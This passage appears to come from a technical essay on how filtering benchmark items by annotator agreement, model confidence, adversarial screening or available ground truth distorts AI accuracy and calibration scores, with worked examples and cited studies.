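Gordon and colleagues calculated r from 100,696 repeated ratings in the Jigsaw data. They sorted comments into 20 groups by the share of toxic votes and estimated f separately for each, because people are less consistent on some comments than on others. Where 55–60% of votes were for toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives an f of 17.6%.

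The next step removes the slips. If a share q of people have "toxic" as their primary label, the expected share of toxic votes is p = q(1 − f) + (1 − q)f. Rearranged, this is

$$q = \frac{p-f}{1-2f}$$

For a comment with six toxic votes out of ten, q is (0.6 − 0.176)/(1 − 0.352), or about 0.65, so the correction turns a 60–40 split into roughly 65–35 and most of the disagreement remains. If the minority's share of votes is smaller than f, the method treats all of those votes as slips and the comment as unanimous. Gordon and colleagues then drew ten primary labels at random for each comment from the corrected shares and scored the system's decision against each one.

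They first applied this to an imaginary system that always gives the majority label. It is perfect by ordinary scoring, but its AUROC against individual opinions was 0.73. The paper's well-known fall from 0.95 to 0.73 therefore compares a real system scored on majority labels with this imaginary system scored on individual opinions. They also tested one real system both ways, and its AUROC fell from 0.973 to 0.726. No system can beat the imaginary system's accuracy, because no single decision about a comment can agree with more people than the majority's choice does. A system could get a somewhat higher AUROC, though, if it ranked comments by how many people would object to them.

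The ideal system's recall was only 0.49, meaning that in about half of the cases where someone held a stable opinion that a comment was toxic, most people considered the comment acceptable. Taking a majority vote removes those opinions from the evaluation.

Without the correction for slips, the ideal system's AUROC would have been 0.70. By this estimate, slips account for only about an eighth of the gap between that score and a perfect one. The estimate is uncertain, because a second way of estimating f, which needs no repeated ratings, put the AUROC at 0.81. Gordon and colleagues also tested the correction on comments that the same person had rated at least three times. It brought measured accuracy 27% closer to the value they got by using each person's most frequent answer, so a lot of noise may remain.

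A majority vote hides more disagreement on some tasks than on others. Measured against individual opinions, the ideal system's accuracy was 99.7% for deciding which meaning of a word a sentence uses, 91% for recognizing everyday objects in small images, 80% for rating adult content, and only 63% for judging the credibility of articles.

A simpler alternative is to use soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each answer. An image that six out of ten experts call positive gets 0.6 instead of 1. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of AUROC that works with these shares. For each pair of images, it uses the chance that one expert would call the higher-ranked image positive and another would call the lower-ranked one negative. If the system ranks a 0.6 image above a 0.4 image, that chance is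 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. If it ranks them the other way round, the chance is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. Ranking the images correctly still raises the system's score, but by much less than it would if every expert called one image positive and none called the other positive.

When Lionetti and colleagues applied soft scoring to skin images and chest X-rays, scores generally fell and moved closer together, and a different model ranked first on several tasks. Rankings were also more consistent when the team resampled the annotations. But soft labels give an expert's slip as much weight as a considered opinion.

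### Calibration when people disagree

Whether a system is well calibrated depends on what counts as a right answer. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argued against the usual standard, agreement with the majority, for questions on which people truly differ. Suppose that, on each of many questions, 60% of people would answer yes and a system says yes with 60% confidence. The system will match the majority every time and look underconfident by 40 points, although its confidence exactly matches the share of people who would say yes.

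In this invented example, two systems each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Annotators are unanimous on 600 questions and split 60–40 on the other 400. System A matches the annotators on 90% of the unanimous questions and states 90% confidence. On the split questions, it always gives the majority's answer and states 60% confidence. System B matches the majority on 90% of each kind of question and always states 90% confidence.

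| How the evaluator scores | A: accuracy | A: confidence minus accuracy | B: accuracy | B: confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops contested questions | 90% | 0 points | 90% | 0 points |
| Uses the majority's answer | 94% | −16 points | 90% | 0 points |
| Uses a randomly chosen annotator's answer | 78% | 0 points | 77.2% | +12.8 points |

An evaluator who drops the contested questions can't tell the systems apart. If the evaluator keeps those questions and scores against the majority vote, system B looks better calibrated. Only a comparison with individual annotators' answers shows that B is just as confident when people are divided as when they are unanimous.

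Baan and colleagues proposed comparing the system's probabilities with people's votes item by item. If people split 60–40 and the system gives the two answers 90% and 10%, it is 30 points off. They also checked whether the system ranks the possible answers as people do, and whether it is as uncertain as they are. They tested these measures on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged, for each item, whether one sentence follows from another. Five annotators would give only a rough idea of how opinion divides on a single item.

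Matching the spread of opinion makes sense when the answer depends on how people react, as it does when annotators judge whether a comment is offensive. Whether a patient has pneumonia does not depend on how radiologists vote, so if a later test can settle the diagnosis, the evaluator should score the model's confidence against the test result. If no test can, the votes show how uncertain experts are, which may still differ from the chance that the patient is ill.

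### Comparing people with machines

Developers often say that a system performs as well as a human expert. An agreement filter can change that comparison because it affects both scores. In the dermatology study, dermatologists led the AI system by 10 points on unanimous clinic photos and trailed it by a point on fully disputed ones. On patients' own photos, their lead shrank from 23 points to 11.

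Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, found a similar pattern in chest X-rays. Five radiologists had labeled 500 films, and the majority vote served as ground truth. The team compared three other radiologists with recent AI models on nine findings, including whether a film shows a support device such as a tube or pacemaker. These are the results for that finding, with Gemini 3 as the model:

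| Panel members who agreed | Films | Radiologists' F1 | Model's F1 | Radiologists' accuracy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 98% | 72% |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 90% | 77% |
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 67% | 62% |
| All films | 500 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 93% | 72% |

The radiologists' F1 fell from 0.98 to 0.72 as agreement dropped, while the model's was about the same at the highest and lowest levels of agreement. The model had a higher F1 than the radiologists on the 50 most contested films, but the majority saw a device in 29 of them, so a program that answered "yes" to all 50 would have an F1 of 0.73. The radiologists' accuracy was 5 points higher than the model's on those films, 21 points higher on all films and 26 points higher on the unanimous ones. In this case, then, keeping only unanimous films makes the model look worse relative to the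 radiologists.

Elangovan and colleagues explain the pattern by modeling each expert's label as a biased coin flip. If a share p of experts gives the majority label, another expert from the same group should give it with probability p. Expected accuracy is therefore 60% on films where the panel split three to two. Across all nine findings, the extra radiologists' average accuracy was 63% on those films and 95% on unanimous ones, close to the prediction. An expert with a 60% chance of being right on each film has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of getting 80 or more out of 100 right. The majority label can also change from panel to panel. If 60% of all radiologists would report a finding, a new panel of five would vote against it about 32% of the time.

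Someone who guesses yes or no at random gets 50% right at any level of agreement, so under the coin model an expert leads a guesser by only 10 points on films with a three-to-two split, compared with nearly 50 points on unanimous films. An evaluator would need about 190 of the contested films before a 10-point lead exceeded the 95% margin of error, but only a handful of unanimous ones. This is a serious argument for the filter if a test is meant to find out who is competent, because contested items add a lot of noise and little information. They can even put systems in the wrong order. Gemini 2.5 looked better than Gemini 3 on the contested films, although Gemini 3 was clearly better on the unanimous ones.

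The coin model, however, describes only someone who votes like a typical panel member. A system that had learned what most radiologists would say could match the majority more often than any single radiologist, so a model that beats experts on contested items did not necessarily do so by luck.

Results on unanimous films can also be misleading if few of the films show the finding. For an enlarged heart, Gemini 3 had an F1 of 0.66 on all films, and the radiologists had 0.68. On the 162 unanimous films, the model's F1 was 0.35, against 0.70 for the radiologists, though the difference in accuracy was just 7 points. Only six of those films showed an enlarged heart, so a few mistakes could have produced most of the F1 gap.

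### When disagreement is a sign of error

Dropping contested items makes an evaluation more accurate if the disagreement comes from wrong labels or badly written questions. For *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) created pairs of conversations between users and an AI agent, with instructions meant to make the agent perform better in one than in the other. They kept a pair only if two language-model judges both preferred the conversation that was meant to be better. To check this filter, they had three annotators judge each of 150 pairs. Most annotators preferred the conversation that was meant to be better in 73% of all 150 pairs, 85% of the 104 that passed the filter, and 39% of the 36 that the first judge rejected.

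The annotators were about as confident on the pairs that passed as on the full set, which suggests that the filter mostly removed wrong labels and not just hard cases. The second judge was less useful because it rejected only ten more pairs, and people agreed with the intended label on eight of them.

Disagreement about offensive language can remain even after careless annotators are excluded. Leonardelli and colleagues used check questions to exclude such annotators, then trained a classifier only on tweets that had split the rest three to two. Its F1 was 0.64, compared with 0.51 when they replaced those tweets' labels with random ones, so the contested labels carried information. Many of the tweets were rhetorical questions or depended on an earlier message that the annotators could not see. Even so, adding contested tweets to clearer ones usually made the classifier slightly worse. That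 may be a reason to leave them out of training, but it doesn't justify leaving them out of a test if the deployed system will have to judge such tweets.

Evaluators should check why annotators disagree before they filter out disputed items. In HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of health conversations, physicians judge whether a model's response meets a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 such cases. For part of the data, a separate group of physicians had recorded what, if anything, made each conversation uncertain. Disagreement was 28.0% where the user had left out information or phrased something ambiguously. It was 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain, about the same as the 13.2% where nothing was.

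A filter on agreement would therefore disproportionately remove conversations in which the user left out facts. Adding those facts would probably reduce disagreement, but it would make the conversations less like those of real users. These categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

HealthBench's physicians also judge responses rather than questions, so dropping every case on which they split would remove different questions for different models. They tend to agree on clearly good or bad responses and split on borderline ones, so a model that often gave borderline responses would lose the most questions. A majority vote could rarely settle a disagreement, because 94% of the cases had only two graders.

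No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas could not tell how much of the disagreement came from physicians who would have changed their own answers. They cite a study in which pathologists looked again at biopsies with borderline abnormal cells and repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. The company could check this for its 200 contested questions by asking the same annotators again a few weeks later. If they often change their answers, the questions may need clearer wording or better-informed annotators. If each annotator gives the same answer as before, the annotators really do disagree with each other, and the assistant's users probably do too.

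## Selecting items by a model's confidence or past answers

The company's third screen kept the 240 questions that an earlier assistant had answered wrongly. Selecting questions this way lowers scores. Scores rise when evaluators count only the answers that a model gave confidently, or leave out questions it did not answer.

### Accuracy on the questions a model chose to answer

In selective prediction, a system answers when its confidence is above some threshold and abstains otherwise. Risk is the share of its answers that are wrong. An evaluator who calculates risk and coverage at every threshold gets a risk–coverage curve. For the 100 invented answers from the first section, the curve has five points:

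| Lowest confidence at which the system answers | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Accuracy on answered questions | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100% | 61 | 39 | 61% | 39% |
| 35% | 90% | 59 | 31 | 66% | 34% |
| 55% | 80% | 55 | 25 | 69% | 31% |
| 75% | 60% | 45 | 15 | 75% | 25% |
| 95% | 40% | 32 | 8 | 80% | 20% |

Accuracy rises from 61% to 80% although no wrong answers have been corrected, and the number of right answers nearly halves. The rise is still informative, because it happens only if confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones. A system that abstained at random would stay at about 61% at any coverage. But an accuracy of 80% means little unless the evaluator also reports the coverage.

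Developers can train a model to move along this curve. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* found that the size of the reward for saying "I don't know" directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and false answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the same reward for admitting uncertainty as for a correct answer. Afterwards the model abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and its accuracy on the ones it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Because it attempted fewer questions, it answered only 18% of the full set correctly, slightly fewer than before. Wrong answers fell much further, from around three quarters of all questions to 27%. Many users would prefer the trained model, but the 40.2% alone doesn't show either change.

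### Refusals and unreadable answers

Some responses contain no answer that a grading program can read, perhaps because the model reached its length limit or ignored the required format. Suppose a model gives readable answers to 900 of 1,000 questions and gets 630 of them right. An evaluator who drops the other 100 reports an accuracy of 70%, and one who counts them as wrong reports 63%. If all 100 contained a right answer that the program missed, the true figure would be 73%. The evaluator has to read a sample of the unreadable responses to estimate how many contain right answers. Users may still find an answer in the wrong format useful, but a response that broke off halfway has failed them too.

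The same choice affects calibration. In Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues used a language model to extract the answer and stated confidence from every response, with instructions to record 100% if the response gave no confidence. If a model leaves out its confidence on a tenth of the questions and gets them all wrong, this rule alone adds 10 points to the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The rule can therefore make a model look more overconfident than it is, although dropping those responses could make it look too good.

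Some evaluators keep abstentions visible by reporting two figures. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, scores accuracy and the avoidance of false answers separately on its factual test. Its published method, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, gives accuracy a weight of 10% in the company's overall index and avoiding false answers 5%.

### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Counting every abstention as a failure also has a drawback, because it rewards guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves that abstaining is never the best choice if a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. A guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure. Of ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one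 gave partial credit.

A model can raise its accuracy on all questions by guessing, and its accuracy on attempted questions by answering only those it is surest of. If it answered one easy question correctly and declined the rest, its accuracy on attempted questions would be 100%.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes putting a confidence target t in the instructions for each question. The scoring works like the rule that Wei and colleagues describe for SimpleQA, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model has a chance p of being right, its expected score for answering is

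$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At a target of 50% a wrong answer costs 1 point, and at 90% it costs 9. In the invented example, the system would answer 80 questions at the 50% target and earn 55 − 25 = 30 points. At the 90% target it would answer only the 40 questions in its top confidence bin, but it is wrong on eight of them, so it would end up with 32 − 72 = −40 points. It would have done better to abstain throughout.

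The proposal's new step is to tell the model the target. When the target is hidden, a high penalty favors cautious models and a low penalty favors bold ones, so the ranking depends on a number the models were not given. An evaluator who states the target can repeat the test at several targets, scoring every question each time, and check whether the model becomes more cautious at higher targets, as it should.

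### Building tests from a model's failures

Adversarial filtering uses a reference model, often called the adversary, to remove questions that are too easy. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trace its early history in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. In SWAG (2018) and its successor HellaSwag (2019), a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short description. For both datasets, language models wrote the wrong options and other models filtered out easy items. HellaSwag used stronger models.

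AFLite, an algorithm from 2020, made the filtering more systematic. It starts with the adversary's internal representation of each item, a list of numbers that summarizes the text. In each round, it trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data and has them predict the labels of the rest. It then removes the items that most classifiers get right, and repeats until few such items remain.

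Other benchmark builders asked people to write questions that a model would fail. For ANLI (2020), crowdworkers wrote items about whether one sentence follows from another and saw immediately whether the model had answered correctly. Humanity's Last Exam used a similar process. Its submission system tested each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and text-only questions on o1-mini and o1-preview as well. Every model had to get a short-answer question wrong. One model could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed.

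If a model got a question right by faulty reasoning, Phan and colleagues encouraged the contributor to change the question, for instance by adding answer options, and try again. So the 70,000 logged attempts probably represent far fewer separate questions, and some questions may have passed because the models happened to answer wrong on the last try.

### The same model, asked again

Luck alone can make a model look much worse on a set built from its own failures. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of answering each of 800 hard questions correctly and an 80% chance on each of 200 easier ones. It gets about 40 hard questions and 160 easier ones right, so its accuracy is 20%. An evaluator then keeps the 800 questions the model got wrong, about 760 hard and 40 easier, and asks them again. This time the model gets about 38 of the hard ones and 32 of the easier ones right. Its accuracy drops to 8.75%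 (70 out of 800), even though its ability hasn't changed.

If the evaluator reuses the original answers, the score is zero. If the evaluator keeps only questions that the model failed twice, the model scores 5.8% on its next attempt.

The loss has a simple formula. Let p be the reference model's chance of success on a question and q the chance of success for the model under test. Over all questions, their averages are p̄ and q̄. If the two models' luck on any one question is unrelated, the tested model's expected score on the reference model's failures is

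$$\bar q - \frac{\text{Cov}(p,q)}{1-\bar p}$$

When a model is tested on its own failures, the covariance is the variance of p, here 0.09, and the score is 0.20 − 0.09/0.80 = 0.0875, or 8.75%. A similar model, perhaps one trained on similar data, tends to fail mostly the same questions, so its score drops nearly as much. If a third model also has an accuracy of 20% but its failures are unrelated to the reference model's, the covariance is zero and it still scores 20%. It would appear more than twice as good as the reference model on this test, although the two are equally accurate on the full pool.

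Choosing a winner by a noisy score causes the opposite error. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined the practice of trying many prompts on the same test questions and reporting the best score. In experiments with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the winning score could be too high, and relying on it could change which system a developer would deploy. Their method selects the prompt using some questions and scores it on others.

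### The reference model and its relatives

Phang and colleagues measured how unfair adversarial filtering is to the model used as the adversary. They filtered four test sets with AFLite, using each of 18 language models in turn as the adversary, and ran all 18 on every filtered set. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80–90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, while guessing gives about 33%.

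The model used to filter a set, called the adversary, usually fell several places in the ranking on that set and never rose. On the last two rounds of ANLI, most models scored at chance. RoBERTa-large, the adversary for those rounds, scored well below chance, which is a clear sign that the set contains questions chosen for that model's particular mistakes.

The ranking of the other models also changed with the choice of adversary, especially on MNLI and a similar test. Some of that change was noise, because filtering had narrowed the scores to a range of about 10 points, where a few answers could change the ranking. On two multiple-choice tests of common sense, stronger models still tended to rank higher.

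Filtering with stronger adversaries also left items on which annotators agreed less, the opposite of what the filter in the previous section does. Such items may be difficult, ambiguous or wrongly labeled. Phang and colleagues advised test builders not to judge a test's difficulty by the adversary's score.

Those experiments used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. The first results on Humanity's Last Exam allow a rough comparison with larger models:

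| Model | Helped select the questions | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% | 84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% | 88 |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% | 83 |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% | 87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% | 82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text only) | No | 8.5% | 73 |
| o3-mini (text only) | No | 13.4% | 80 |

The models not used in the selection did better on average, but three of the four were newer reasoning models, which may have been stronger. Grok 2, which was not used to screen questions, scored about as low as GPT-4o, and o3-mini did best although it is a close relative of o1. These scores therefore can't show how much the selection lowered the reference models' scores. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress, since models sometimes guess a right answer they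 had missed before.

### How much of the calibration error came from the filter

Phan and colleagues took the high calibration errors as a sign that models state false answers confidently and fail to recognize what they cannot do. Their measure is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy across bins, so it is never smaller than the expected calibration error and gives more weight to large gaps.

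The filter could have produced errors of this size on its own. About 13,000 of the 70,000 attempts, or 19%, defeated the screening models. A model that states 81% confidence on every attempt and is right on 81% of them is perfectly calibrated. But if an evaluator keeps only the 19% that the model got wrong, and the model gives the same answers again, its accuracy is zero and its calibration error is 81 percentage points. Repeated answers are likely because Phan and colleagues set the randomness of most models' output to zero for the test.

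That is an extreme case, because each screening model probably also failed many questions that another solved. If a calibrated model was wrong on half of all attempts and always stated 50% confidence, the filter would produce an error of about 50 points. An error above 80 points would then have to include real overconfidence.

Filtering would distort measured calibration much less for a model that could tell which questions it was likely to fail. In the example with 800 hard and 200 easier questions, suppose the model states 5% confidence on the hard ones and 80% on the easier ones. When it retries the 800 questions it failed, its accuracy falls to 8.75%, but its confidence still matches its results on both kinds of question. If it instead states 20% confidence on every question, it is calibrated on the full pool but 11 points overconfident on the questions it failed. The published errors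 therefore show that the models couldn't recognize these questions as ones they would fail, but not that the models are 80 points overconfident on questions in general.

Results from less filtered questions suggest that the overconfidence is real but usually much smaller. It averaged 9 points in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. It was 51 points for the model that tried to resolve open conjectures in geometry. No reference model had screened those conjectures, but mathematicians had so far failed to settle them. The filter therefore probably accounts for a large part of the errors on Humanity's Last Exam, at least for the models that did the screening. To measure how large, an evaluator would need the same models' answers and confidence on the rejected questions.

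### Removing only the questions that every model gets right

Some benchmark builders remove easy questions without requiring that models fail the rest. In 2024, Wang and colleagues built MMLU-Pro from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They dropped questions that more than four of eight small open models had answered correctly. They also added harder questions and raised the number of options from four to as many as ten, which lowers the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to as little as 10%. Models scored 16–33 points lower than on MMLU, but the filter explains only part of the drop.

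*Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) defines easy questions more strictly, as those that all seven of its reference models answer correctly with confidence above 80%. The method drops a random 90% of these questions and keeps the rest so that later evaluators can notice if a new model fails them. It drops questions that all seven models answer correctly from the options alone, a sign that the test may have leaked into their training data. It also removes some questions from groups of near-duplicates.

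These steps cut MMLU from 14,042 questions to 8,000, and the best model's accuracy fell from 84.1% to 74.3%. That model must have been right on about 97% of the dropped questions, by the formula in the second section. The ranking of the 11 models tested hardly changed, and on the filtered sets it agreed better with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two responses they prefer.

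This time, filtering did not lower the reference models' scores more than the others'. The six reference models among the 11 tested lost 9.8–13.4 points on MMLU, and the other five models lost 11.1–15.9. Because a question counted as easy only if all seven reference models got it right, the filter did not single out any one model's mistakes. This is a reason to prefer it to a filter built around one adversary, although the comparison between the two groups is inexact because most of the non-reference models were also weaker.

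### Tests meant to separate strong models

Builders of hard tests can argue that they meant to compare models, not to estimate how often a model errs in use. When Humanity's Last Exam appeared in January 2025, leading models already scored over 90% on MMLU, which left little room to show differences between them. A harder test can show those differences, and its builders can fairly leave out questions that no longer distinguish any models.

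Humanity's Last Exam has served that purpose well. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported results on HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from the exam. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%, GPT-6 Astra 64%, Claude Fable 5.1 60% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 37%. These models are far stronger than the ones that screened the questions in 2024, so the particular mistakes of GPT-4o or o1 probably affect the ranking much less now. The scores still don't show how often the models err on ordinary academic questions, because the set contains only questions that the best models once got wrong.

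Removing easy questions makes differences look larger without necessarily making them more certain. CritPt v2 is a test of 70 research-level physics questions. For its index, Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the other 40, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both still solve the 30 dropped questions, their scores on all 70 are 84% and 78%. The gap shrinks from 11 points to about 6, but it is between four and five questions either way, so the evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better is about equally strong.

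Choosing items by a more elaborate method may not help much either. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) used a method from school testing to measure how strongly success on each question correlated with a model's overall score. They then removed up to 20% of the questions, starting with the weakest correlations, but this did little to reduce the noise in the scores. The main gain from dropping easy questions is therefore a saving in computation, which can be large. SMART filtering removed 69% of ARC, a set of school science questions, with practically no effect on how models ranked.

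The defense fails when someone reads the score as a measure of everyday performance. Artificial Analysis describes its index as covering "tasks reflecting real-world usage today", although HLE-Diamond and the hard part of CritPt v2 each make up 10% of it. A buyer can use the index to compare models, but not to work out how often any of them will be wrong.

Easy questions matter for measuring reliability because users ask so many of them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising. The top five models got 96–98% right on a single try, but 80.5–92.4% when they had to succeed consistently over repeated tries and closely related prompts. Occasional random slips would produce roughly that drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time gets four independent tries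 all right about 89% of the time. The benchmark favors prompts on which a failure would be surprising, so the exact rates may not hold for other easy questions. But a filter that drops every question a few models answered correctly once would remove most prompts like these, and the score would no longer reflect the occasional failures on them.

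## Keeping only items whose ground truth is available

The company's fourth screen removed 60 questions, such as why bread collapses in the oven, because no program could grade the answers. Evaluators can also lack the ground truth because nobody paid for a check, a decision prevented the outcome, or the event hasn't happened yet. Medical researchers met this problem early. Confirming a diagnosis may take a biopsy or an operation, so doctors mostly confirm it in patients whose first test was positive.

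### When a test's result decides which cases get checked

Suppose a blood test flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to have a disease. Doctors do a biopsy on all 100 and find the disease in 80. They also do one on 90 of the 900 unflagged patients, chosen at random, and find it in 4 (all figures invented):

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 900 |
| Had a biopsy | 100 | 90 |
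| Disease found | 80 | 4 |
| Estimated cases among all patients | 80 | 40 |

A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom it flags. Among the patients who had a biopsy, the test flagged 80 of the 84 with the disease, or 95%. But only a tenth of the unflagged patients, 90 people, had a biopsy, so the 4 cases found among them suggest about 40 in the whole unflagged group. The test therefore flagged 80 of about 120 cases, a sensitivity of about 67%. Statisticians call this error "verification bias."

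Begg and Greenes (1983), in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias*, gave the general correction:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{f\,d_+}{f\,d_+ + (1-f)\,d_-}$$

Here f is the share of all patients whom the test flags. Among checked patients, d₊ is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, and d₋ is the share of unflagged patients who do. In the example, the formula gives 0.08/(0.08 + 0.04), or 67%.

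The correction works if, among patients with the same test result, those who had a biopsy are no more likely to be ill than those who did not. The missing diagnoses are then missing at random, as defined in the second section. If doctors also use recorded symptoms to decide whom to biopsy, an analyst can estimate d₊ and d₋ separately for each group of symptoms. But if doctors choose unflagged patients who look ill in ways nobody recorded, the rate of 4 cases in 90 is too high for unflagged patients as a whole. The test then missed fewer cases than estimated, and its true sensitivity is above 67%.

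Even with random checks, the corrected figure is imprecise because it is based on only four cases. The 95% confidence interval for d₋ is about 1% to 11%, so sensitivity could be from about 45% to 88%. If doctors had checked no unflagged patients, measured sensitivity would be 100% for any test that flagged at least one real case.

The same missing checks make the test look worse by other measures. Specificity, the share of healthy people the test does not flag, is 81% among the checked patients but about 98% after correcting for the missing checks. Overall accuracy rises from 87% to 94% with the same correction. Whether the missing checks make the test look better or worse therefore depends on the measure.

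If a program flagged answers that looked false and the company's staff checked only those, they would learn how often a flag is right, but not how many false answers the program misses. They could estimate that number by also checking a random sample of unflagged answers, which should be fairly large because errors among them may be rare. The same problem arises when people read only the AI transcripts that a monitor has flagged.

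### Outcomes that a decision prevents

Doctors could have done a biopsy on any of the unflagged patients, but sometimes no such check is possible. In the United States, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, partly by predicting whether the defendant would come back to court. Nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have come back, so a developer whose algorithm makes the same prediction can score it only on defendants whom judges released.

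Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Judges see things that the records leave out, such as how a defendant behaves in the courtroom, so a released defendant may be a lower risk than a jailed one with an identical record. The outcomes are therefore not missing at random, and reweighting by what is on record won't correct the error.

One solution, called contraction, relies on some judges being stricter than others. If a court assigns cases roughly at random, its judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a strict judge releases 80 of 100, of whom 12 fail to return to court. The evaluator takes the lenient judge's 90 and has the algorithm pick the 10 riskiest to jail. The lenient judge released all of the remaining 80, so the court knows whether they returned. If only 9 of them failed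 to, the algorithm did better than the strict judge while releasing just as many people.

This method can show what happens when an algorithm jails more people than the lenient judge did, but not when it releases someone whom that judge jailed. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used differences between judges in this way, among other methods, to study bail in New York City. They estimated that an algorithm could cut the crime rate, a term they use to cover missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people.

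A software company that judges a coding assistant by the bugs in its released code also has selective labels, because reviewers have already rejected the patches they distrusted. Unlike the courts, the company can still run a rejected patch on a test system.

### Questions about the future

The ground truth for a forecast is missing only for a while. The company's first screen dropped the question of whether mortgage rates would fall next year, but the company could have recorded the assistant's forecast and scored it a year later. Paleka, Goel and colleagues call this approach the gold standard in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). It can take months or years, so researchers usually backtest instead. They restrict a model to information available by some past date and ask it about events that have happened since. This means keeping only questions that have resolved,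 meaning their answers are now known.

Keeping only resolved questions can reveal the answers. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. The question had resolved as "no" by 2025, so a backtest that year could include it. A "yes" could not have been confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. A model that knows it is taking the backtest in 2025 can therefore work out the answer without knowing anything about her health.

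The filter can also reverse a ranking. Imagine 100 questions that each ask whether some event will happen within ten years. Half of the events will happen, five in each year. After two years, 10 questions have resolved, all as "yes", and the other 90 are still open. One forecaster gives every event a 50% chance, and another says that every event is certain:

| Forecast | Brier score on the 10 resolved questions | Brier score on all 100 |
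|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always 100% | 0 | 0.50 |

Lower scores are better, so the reckless forecaster looks perfect after two years but proves worse than the cautious one after ten. The cautious forecaster is perfectly calibrated on the full set but looks underconfident by 50 points on the resolved questions.

Real datasets contain far fewer such questions. Paleka and colleagues examined a 2024 dataset that kept only questions resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. Some had much later deadlines, such as whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. At least 3.8% of the dataset's questions had resolved early, so a model could deduce their answers without forecasting. In a 2025 dataset of questions resolved by August 2024, the share was at least 10%. If a model is right on 70% of ordinary questions and deduces the answer to all of these, its accuracy rises by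 about 1 point in the first dataset and 3 points in the second. That could reverse the ranking of two closely matched models, but it would not make a poor forecaster look good.

Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports have a more serious bias. Newspapers report what happened and rarely mention dull things that everyone correctly expected not to happen. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could use shortcuts to answer the yes-or-no questions in one such dataset with over 80% accuracy. They also judged that more than 90% of its questions were too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand. One was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. The dataset's builders had tried to balance it by adding altered questions with the opposite answer, but those were just as oddly specific. Questions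 written from news also tend to leave out companies that have since failed, which is the survivorship bias that Kong and colleagues described in financial tests.

Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if, by the time of the evaluation, people could have verified every possible outcome. In practice, this mostly means selecting questions by deadline. A question about whether something will happen by the end of 2024 is suitable for a test in 2025, whether the answer was "yes" in March or "no" in December. Fund researchers did much the same when they started from a list of funds that existed on a given date. Like a deadline, that date doesn't depend on how things turned out. The rule leaves fewer questions and removes the long-range ones, so the score applies only to short-range forecasts.

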